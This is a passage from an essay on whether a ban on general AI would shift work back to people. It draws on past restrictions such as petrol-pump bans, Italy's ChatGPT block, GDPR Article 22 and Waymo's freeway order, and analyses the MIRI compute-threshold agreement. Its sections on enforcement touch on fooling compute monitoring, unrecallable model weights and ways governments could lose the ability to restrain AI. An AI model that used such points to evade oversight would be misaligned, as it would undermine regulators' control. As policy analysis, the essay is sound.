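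Rangarajan also reported that nearly 34,000 officers had taken some kind of computer course by January 1993, and that 18,500 people had learned to operate ledger machines or enter data. This training is the clearest evidence of investment in people in the episode, and it came after the restriction eased. Banks had put much less effort into training staff to work without the machines.

### Attendants at the petrol pump

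New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon did so in 1951, both in the name of safety and jobs. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states with such a ban in 1968 and only these two by 1992. Under the bans, a paid attendant does work that the driver would otherwise do unpaid. Both would use the same pump, so the bans change who does the work without removing a machine.

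New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has been effective. The fine is $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for each later one, according to *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants*, from the Knee Center, a university research group on regulation. Offences are also easy to spot from the road.

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, estimated how much paid work petrol stations needed for full service and for self-service. They used American census returns from between 1977 and 1992, which record how many people each station employed and how many gallons it sold through each kind of pump. Their model assumes that every fill-up occupies a car, a pump and a person for about four minutes. At 10.5 gallons per fill-up, an attendant who worked 34 hours a week without a pause could sell 278,460 gallons a year. Real attendants spend much of the day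 waiting, and they found that stations employed about 1.58 people for each 278,460 gallons of full service and about 1.22 for the same amount of self-service. A station that sold 700,000 gallons a year therefore needed four attendants if they filled the tanks and three if the customers did.

A self-service station still had three attendants because few pumps took cards in those years and someone had to collect the money. The saving is probably larger now. In May 2023 Oregon had 3.06 service attendants for every 1,000 jobs, while neighbouring Washington, where drivers serve themselves, had 0.85, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. These figures include people who change oil and tyres, so they overstate the number of pump attendants in both states.

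At Washington's rate, Oregon would have had about 4,300 fewer attendants, but that doesn't mean the ban created 4,300 jobs. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) similarly compared all petrol station workers, including cashiers, and found 9,810 in Oregon, 2,407 more than the 7,403 it would have had at Washington's rate. The years and definitions differ, but cashiers may explain part of the gap between the two estimates, because Johnson and Romeo found that the bans slowed the spread of convenience stores, which need cashiers.

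The same office estimated that the ban added at most 3 to 5 cents to the price of a gallon. If Oregon's drivers buy about 1.5 billion gallons a year, that comes to $45 million to $75 million, or roughly $19,000 to $31,000 for each extra job. The average attendant in Oregon earned $28,240 in 2020, so drivers were paying about the amount of the attendants' wages.

A better test became possible at the start of 2018, when Oregon permitted self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. In *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, Melo (2024) compared price changes in those counties with changes in the larger ones, where the ban remained, and found that self-service reduced the price by 4.4 cents a gallon. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he explains that he used daily prices for individual stations from 2016 to 2019 and calculated a saving of about $90 a year for a household with three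 drivers. He expects a larger effect in cities because wages are higher there.

Oregon extended self-service to the rest of the state in August 2023, though with conditions that protect most of the jobs. In 16 counties, including all the large cities, a station may offer self-service at no more than half of its pumps and only while an attendant is on duty, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*. The station must also charge the same price at self-service and attended pumps. The East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) reported that the motoring organisation AAA therefore expected no fall in prices. The Knee Center saw no clear change in Oregon's prices afterwards, though swings in the price of oil could have hidden a change of a few cents.

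Employment has not collapsed either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6,990 service attendants in Oregon in May 2020 and 5,950 in May 2023, three months before the law changed. WageDex's *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants in Oregon*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives 6,080 for May 2024. The fall came before the repeal, and New Jersey, which did not repeal its ban, had a similar fall, from 10,180 to 8,910. Oregon stations were already short of applicants. *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?* (Trueherz, 2024) reports 596 vacancies for attendants in 2022, 93 per cent of which employers described as hard to fill. One chain cut staff after the change, but the owner of a station in Bend said in KTVZ's *‘We’re here to help’* that only 15 to 20 per cent of customers were serving themselves a month later.

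Attendants can pump gas, and many people like having them do it. *N.J. voters still don't want to pump their own gas* (Wildstein, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of New Jersey voters wanted to keep the ban and 24 per cent wanted self-service. The proportions were almost the same in 2012. A restriction can evidently last for generations if it costs each driver only a few dollars a month and provides a visible service.

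There is little sign that banning self-service petrol has made anyone better at the attendant's job, which needs no experience or education, according to the Knee Center. After seventy years of having someone else pump their petrol, many Oregonians lacked a skill that other Americans learn as teenagers, and they began to learn it when the ban ended. The magazine Reason reported that after the state first allowed self-service in rural counties, some people complained on Facebook that they did not know how to pump petrol. Attendants told Trueherz that they now spend much of their time showing customers how to use the card reader and the nozzle. Drivers had been putting diesel into petrol cars, and one lost control of the nozzle and sprayed fuel inside her car.

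### Mines that a soldier has to fire

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits member countries from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition excludes charges that go off only when a soldier presses a switch, so they remain legal.

Armies used this distinction. The treaty bans the American Claymore, a curved block of explosive that throws out about 700 steel balls, if a tripwire sets it off, but allows it if a soldier fires it by wire. The United States never joined the treaty, but it developed Spider as an alternative to mines. When an intruder touches one of its tripwires, Spider alerts a remote operator, who decides whether to launch a grenade. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. It kept directional charges that soldiers fire by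 hand, and its forces later began work on a charge that leaps into the air and explodes on an operator's command.

There is no count of how many soldiers took over the mines' work, but the labour involved helps explain why armies found the exchange expensive. A simple mine can cost as little as $3 and stays active for years without an operator. Watching one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people's work at 40 hours each. Systems like Spider reduce the number of people needed by letting one person watch many charges, but the operator has to stay within range, keep a working connection to the weapon and react in time. However, an operator who can see the target can let a child or a retreating comrade pass, and troops can switch the system off and take it home. For guarding a base, an operator-controlled system may well be better than a mine. Guarding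 Finland's border with Russia this way would take a very large number of operators, because the border is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

Soldiers have to learn to use these weapons, as with any new equipment, but nearly all the design effort went into sensors, radios and firing devices. The soldier makes one decision in an otherwise automatic process, as in rules that require human review of automated decisions. The legal definition encouraged this because it concerned only how the weapon goes off. If a ban on general AI similarly depended on whether a human made the final decision, companies could comply by paying people to approve the software's recommendations, though these jobs might require little more than attention.

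Some of the countries that felt they needed mines most have since left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said the threat from Russia, which never joined, had changed their position. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although under the treaty's terms a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war.

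These departures count against the second premise, that the ban holds, and also bear on the fourth. Operator-fired charges, artillery, drones and anti-vehicle mines were legal throughout, yet the five governments still wanted the option of a cheap weapon that needs no one to watch it. They may also have had political reasons, such as showing Russia that they would fight, so the withdrawals should not be treated purely as a judgment on human operators. But New Jersey can tolerate slow or costly attendants because its security does not depend on who pumps petrol. A government that thinks its survival depends on a task is much less willing to accept a human substitute that does it worse, especially when a hostile neighbour is still using the machine.

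## What happened when AI itself was restricted

Governments have also restricted AI itself, though mostly for a short time, in one place or for one kind of work. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The European Union limits fully automated decisions, Illinois bars AI from providing therapy, and California has ordered Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways. Researchers have carefully measured what users did next only in the Italian case.

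### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting personal information to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, then four months old, and restored access on 28 April after answering the authority's concerns. Programmers in nearby countries kept access to ChatGPT throughout, so economists could compare them with Italian programmers on GitHub, where people store and share code.

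Kreitmeir and Raschky published results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) before the block had ended. A year later they replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for all four weeks of the block and for a month afterwards.

| Study | GitHub users | Period compared | Effect of the block on Italians |
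|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Software releases down by about half, among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | About 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change in output; less experienced users more active |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4 per cent; novices down 15.2 per cent |

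The 50 per cent fall in the first row involves very few people. About 960 of the Italians in the sample listed a company or other organisation, and on a typical day 2.4 per cent of such users published a release, which is a version of a program that others can download and install. The fall therefore means that about a dozen fewer people published each day, for two days. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and the effect on releases was gone in the next three working days.

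The replacement study measured whether each user did any productive work on a given day. Users who had joined GitHub since 2017 were about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes remained statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the increase in activity mostly did not. More experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), though that evidence is also weaker. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been misleading beginners. They cite a test in which it gave wrong answers to 52 per cent of 517 programming questions, and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also say ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

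Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, and different definitions explain only part of this. Their novices are the newest quarter of users, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is about half the sample. Bonabi and colleagues also counted contributions instead of active days. But they found that overall output fell 8 per cent in the first week alone, a week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. So it is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners. The average effect was small in any case. Italian users made about six contributions a week, so a 6.4 per cent fall is about one and a half fewer contributions over the four weeks.

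Some Italians bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky combined data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have searched for without it. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index. They fell back over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN and no longer needed to search. The number of Italians connecting to the anonymity network Tor through unlisted entry points was nearly 10 per cent higher over the week. But many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so some users probably lost access.

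Programmers could also switch to another AI system. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard did too, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in the EU. Bonabi and colleagues looked for switching to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the first group and 8.5 per cent in the second. They see no evidence of switching because the gap is within the margin of error, but a modest amount of switching would produce a gap of about that size. Their check on VPNs is less convincing. They looked only at the first week, assuming that few people had set up a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day.

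If losing AI put pressure on programmers to improve themselves, they might have learned more during Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT, but there was no visible increase in learning. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers in Italy took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, though the result is only weakly significant. The study counted a language as taken up when a programmer first used it in a project, even if they had pasted in ChatGPT's code without understanding it. The fall may therefore partly reflect less pasting.

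In 2023 ChatGPT answered questions in a browser window and was often wrong. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar block would take away much more. The Italian figures are therefore a poor guide to how much output would fall, but they are probably a better guide to how quickly people would look for a way around the block.

### A human in every decision

The EU's restriction on automated decisions is much older and wider. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions, such as a loan refusal, that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Even under those two exceptions, the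 person can ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

A lender can comply by going back to loan officers, or by keeping the software and paying someone to approve its recommendations. If it receives 10,000 applications a week, reading each one properly for half an hour would take 125 full-time staff. Spending a minute on each of the software's recommendations would take about four. If the law accepts a one-minute check, very little of the work goes to people.

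Courts have tried to prevent this. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked about her score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature on the refusal is therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22. But someone still has to establish how much the lender relied on the score, and SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers consider it important but not decisive. Earlier in 2023 a Dutch appeal court had similarly found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

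Research on human reviewers gives some support to the courts' suspicion. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. The low rate alone does not prove that they were rubber-stamping, because reviewers would also rarely change the results of good software. But clerks also said they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

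Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a counterexample. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about each family and the authority to act on it. Reviewers can evidently exercise real judgement if an organisation gives them the means, though this takes more than a quick look at each case.

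Article 22 doesn't require an organisation to make its reviewers any better at the job. The EU's AI Act goes further. It will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though these duties do not apply yet. Strict enforcement could create some design pressure on people, as the fifth premise requires. But training may not achieve much. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices tend to accept a machine's wrong advice, and that neither training nor instructions prevented this.

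The EU has been considering whether to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the change from its first draft. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a later draft kept the prohibition but eased the exception for contracts, by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

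None of this is law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position.

### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI, two months after Nevada passed a similar law. The Illinois act reserves therapy for "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals", who may still use AI for administrative work. Other states chose milder rules. According to Vaidya, who covers virtual healthcare for TechTarget, New Jersey forbids advertising an AI system as a licensed professional, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose certain information to users.

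On paper, the Illinois law leaves therapy entirely to people, but several alternatives remain available. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) notes that meditation guides such as Calm are still legal, and levon003's blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) notes that the act also exempts peer support and religious counselling. The broadest alternative is a general chatbot. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says some therapy apps have left the state but patients can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. She also doubts that the maximum fine of $10,000 will deter large companies. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association makes the same point about general chatbots in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) and would prefer federal rules.

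Nobody seems to have published figures on what users did after the apps left. Most of them probably did not find a therapist. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* reports that nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy have no access to it. A ban does not lower the cost of therapy or shorten the waiting lists. Some users may also not want a therapist. The same article cites a 2024 poll in which 55 per cent of American adults under 30 said they would be more comfortable discussing their mental health with a confident AI chatbot than with a person.

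The supply of therapists also can't grow quickly. If a therapist sees 25 clients a week, replacing an app with 100,000 weekly users would take 4,000 therapists. A clinical counsellor in Illinois needs a master's degree and then at least two years of supervised practice, so even if the 2025 law drew many more people into training, few would qualify before the end of the decade. A therapist could replace the app for any one client, but there are too few therapists to replace it for everyone, so the fourth premise, that people can do the task instead, doesn't hold for clients as a whole.

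If users mostly moved to ChatGPT, the law may have replaced specialised products with a general one. A ban on general AI would do the reverse, because it would remove ChatGPT but could leave a narrow therapy app legal. Comparing therapists' bookings and chatbot use in Illinois with those in neighbouring states would show how much demand went to each, but the chatbot companies hold the data on chatbot use.

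### Driverless cars off the freeway

California's restriction on Waymo took effect on 11 November 2026 and became public six days later. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard. It had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

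The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway trips in only some of them. Rides on city streets continue, so a passenger going from San Francisco to the airport can take a slower Waymo, a taxi with a human driver or a train, or stay home. No public figures show how passengers divided among these options, and a few weeks of data would be hard to interpret anyway because the pause ran into Thanksgiving.

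Some of the work must have gone to human drivers. This is an easy case for the fourth premise, since millions of Californians can already drive on a freeway. It doesn't support the fifth for the same reason: a ride-hailing company that wants more freeway drivers can offer higher fares without making anyone a better driver.

The pressure to improve is on Waymo's software. The restriction lasts until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and losing freeway rides each week gives it a reason to fix how its cars recognise work zones. Testing on freeways continues with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The rule keeps these specialists in the car, but their work helps Waymo develop cars that don't need them.

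### When only one supplier is barred

In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, known as Claude, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and in early March the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model. A federal judge suspended the order later that month.

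The agencies that replaced Claude were looking for another model, and they do not seem to have seriously considered giving the work back to officials. When only one supplier is banned, the third premise, that no permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost, is clearly false. Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, even though similar competing models were already on sale. Replacing a model with trained people would take far longer, so a government that banned general AI would probably have to allow years for the change or accept that some work would stop.

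### What a longer and wider restriction would change

The Italian block was too short to show whether people would invest in their own skills. In mid-April the authority published the conditions OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month, so a programmer could expect ChatGPT back within weeks and had little reason to enroll in a course. The absence of a training boom in Italy is therefore weak evidence against the fifth premise.

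Local restrictions, like export controls, make evasion look easier than it would be under a worldwide ban. For example, Italians who used a VPN were reaching a service that was still legal in France.

These restrictions also affected too few people to show how employers would respond to the wider shortage of workers that a general ban might cause. When one state bans AI in one occupation, employers can recruit from other states and occupations without much effect on wages.

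Article 22 avoids some of these problems because it has applied across a large economy for more than eight years. Companies have had time and a legal reason to train people to make the decisions themselves, but many have instead kept the software and added a reviewer. Under a ban on general AI, companies could still do this wherever narrow AI could make the recommendation, and it would still be cheaper than training someone to decide without one.

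## Which machines a ban on general AI would leave in use

Lenders covered by Article 22 could keep their software because the rule restricts who makes the final decision. A ban on general AI would restrict the machines themselves, so the third premise, that no permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost, depends on which machines the law bans. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed draft, an international agreement. It targets superintelligence, but they set its limits low enough to halt development before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research. It would also let people keep using existing AI systems.

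When a ban on general AI took effect, machines would keep doing the work they already do. The ban would stop better machines from taking over more work later, and any pressure on people to improve would have to come from that restriction.

### Why the drafts limit computing

A law against general AI needs a test of generality, and nobody has a good one. A pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic, while a chatbot that drafts sound contracts can fail at something easy. Legislators could list the tasks that count and set a pass mark, but a developer could then avoid the ban by building a system that can't do one of them. Regulators also couldn't apply the test until someone had built the system, which is too late if the system is dangerous.

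Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. They adapted their definition of AI itself from an American whistleblower bill and admit it may be broad enough to cover spellcheckers. They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a system. Their proposed agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the system could do.

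Inspectors can check compliance with a compute threshold because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such limits in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate every year as training methods improve.

One alternative is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better methods reduce the loss, so such a limit would register improvements that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model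 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that it has drawbacks. The measure excludes reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company might therefore respect the limit and still produce a much more capable system. The commitment would also be voluntary, which makes it much weaker than a ban.

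### What the MIRI agreement permits

The agreement counts training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

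The ceiling of 10²⁴ floating-point operations is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave some room for better training methods.

The agreement would also give governments 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at a good speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

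Inspectors would have to tell whether a facility was training a new model or running an old one. With current methods, chips exchange far more data during training than when running a model, so slow connections between them can make training impractical without disrupting users. If inspectors still couldn't be sure, the agreement would require the operator to switch the chips off. That requirement could take more machines out of use than any other in the agreement, because it would also apply to harmless work.

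Scher and colleagues expect people to keep using current versions of services such as ChatGPT under the agreement. The agreement could do little about some models, because developers have published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall the copies. It also allows exceptions to the ceiling for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and encourages research on AI for specific applications.

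### How its authors tried to prevent substitution

Scher and colleagues expected developers to look for ways around a limit on computing. Better methods also improve AI, so progress would continue if only computing were limited. Their agreement therefore restricts research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across many scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips, because both would make data centres easier to hide. They defined AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop another kind of AI that the law did not mention.

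The research ban was wider in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would have restricted improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" and all research on AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The later text focuses on training and on work that leads towards superintelligence. Making an existing model cheaper to run therefore seems legal, though the commentary still lists the algorithms used to run models among those a ban would need to cover.

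In both versions, the definition of methods used to create frontier models also excludes prompting and other methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, so a company could probably keep giving an old model better instructions, documents and software tools. Many of the engineers who now train models would probably move to this work after a ban.

All of these provisions are meant to stop one machine from replacing another. They let permitted machines take over more human work because their purpose is to prevent extinction. MIRI's leaders do favour human enhancement, but mainly as a way to make AI safe.

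### Five years under a fixed threshold

Suppose the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ and the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After five years, a model trained at the ceiling would be as good as one trained with today's methods on 243 (3⁵) times as much computing, which is about 80 times what DeepSeek used for V3.

Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts it at about six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly later developers can match a level of ability already reached, and suggests that this rate might be 60 times a year. At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year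 from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

A research ban would slow the gains. If it halved the growth rate, five years would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The table shows how many times as much computing it would take, using today's methods, to match a model trained at the ceiling five years from now.

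| Yearly gain in efficiency | No research ban | Ban halves the growth rate | Ban cuts it by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 25 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 243 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 7,776 | 88 | 2.4 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 778 million | 28,000 | 7.7 |

The figure of 778 million mainly shows that a rate of 60 is unlikely to last five years. The other rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

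Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Progress under a low ceiling could therefore be slower than the historical rate. But progress may have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extra computing also reduces loss, so this figure can't be converted directly into a new rate for the table.

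The list of approved techniques should also help, because a developer could not openly use a forbidden method above 10²² operations. But nobody checks runs below that level. After five years of progress at half Epoch AI's rate, an unchecked run of 10²² operations would be equivalent to about 9 × 10²³ operations with current methods, almost as much as the largest legal run today.

Officials could lower the thresholds, and the agreement lets its director-general do so immediately for thirty days. But to offset a 7,776-fold gain, they would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two hours. If the research ban halves the growth rate, the ceiling would not have to fall as far, but the same chips could still reach it in about eight days. As the thresholds fell, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher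 and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

So a compute threshold without an effective research ban would probably not keep more capable machines away for five years. Better models trained within the limits would be evidence against the third premise, and better models trained in secret would be evidence against the second.

### Whether governments could enforce it

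*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the agreement's co-authors, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Governments could recover from some of these losses. If someone learned to fool the monitoring equipment, for example, engineers could improve it. It would be harder to gather up chips that had spread to thousands of owners, and almost impossible to withdraw a training method or a model once it was public.

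Models are especially hard to withdraw because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government has a way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. So even a law that tried to withdraw existing AI from users would leave a lot of it running.

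Barnett would let people keep using existing systems only while those systems can't substantially help anyone build dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 met this condition, but it is now doubtful that current models do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate is rough, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

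A ban drafted today might therefore have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Barnett describes two ways to control use. Under the first, inspectors would look for forbidden work, such as AI research, and a law firm could keep reviewing contracts with the best existing model. Under the second, data centres could run only approved models, and the firm might have to go back to an older one.

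People who think a ban is enforceable mostly point, as Miotti does, to how few companies make AI chips and how visible large data centres are. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. The agreement also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for inspectors to interview. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. Barnett agrees that governments can still act if they start tracking chips soon, and expects leaders worried enough to halt their own AI projects to be willing to stop other countries' too.

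These arguments are fairly convincing about large data centres, at least while the US and Chinese governments both want the ban, but they are weaker about research. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and judging by the table, the threshold would probably not last long without it.

### The falling price of permitted machines

A permitted machine also has to be cheap enough to use, and existing AI is getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. These are the costs of running models and are separate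 from the training efficiency in the table above.

The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. A ban would probably slow the fall further, because some of the savings come from new models and better chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5 to 10 times a year and attributes about 3 times a year to better algorithms. The research ban might stop some of those improvements.

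Even a much slower fall in the price of computing would matter to an employer deciding whether to train people. Suppose an existing model needs $100 of computing to do a job that a person does for $30. If the price fell 4.7-fold a year, the model would cost about $21 after one year and would replace the person. If the ban slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the replacement would take three years. An employer who expected that would have little reason to pay for a two-year course.

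Prices could also rise for a while, because the agreement lets its governing council cap chip production and operators would have to pay for monitoring. But the stock of chips is already large. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models.

### Tasks that would still lack a machine

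People already use AI for a good deal of office work. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Under the MIRI agreement, they could keep using AI this way. Narrow systems such as Waymo's cars could also stay in use and improve.

Existing models still fall short on some work. In November 2026, *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but the result fits the idea that models do well on questions with clear answers and less well on a whole job.

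The number of tasks left without a machine would depend on the type of ban. Each row of the table includes the tasks in the row above and adds more.

| Type of ban | Machines still in use | Tasks without a machine |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement as drafted | Existing models, small new ones, approved narrow AI | Those that existing models do badly |
| Only approved models may run | Older general models, narrow AI | Those that only the newest models do well |
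| No system may pass a test of generality, as Hoel proposes | Narrow AI, ordinary software | Much of the writing, analysis and programming now done with AI |
| Operators must switch AI chips off | Software on ordinary computers | Nearly everything that AI does in data centres |

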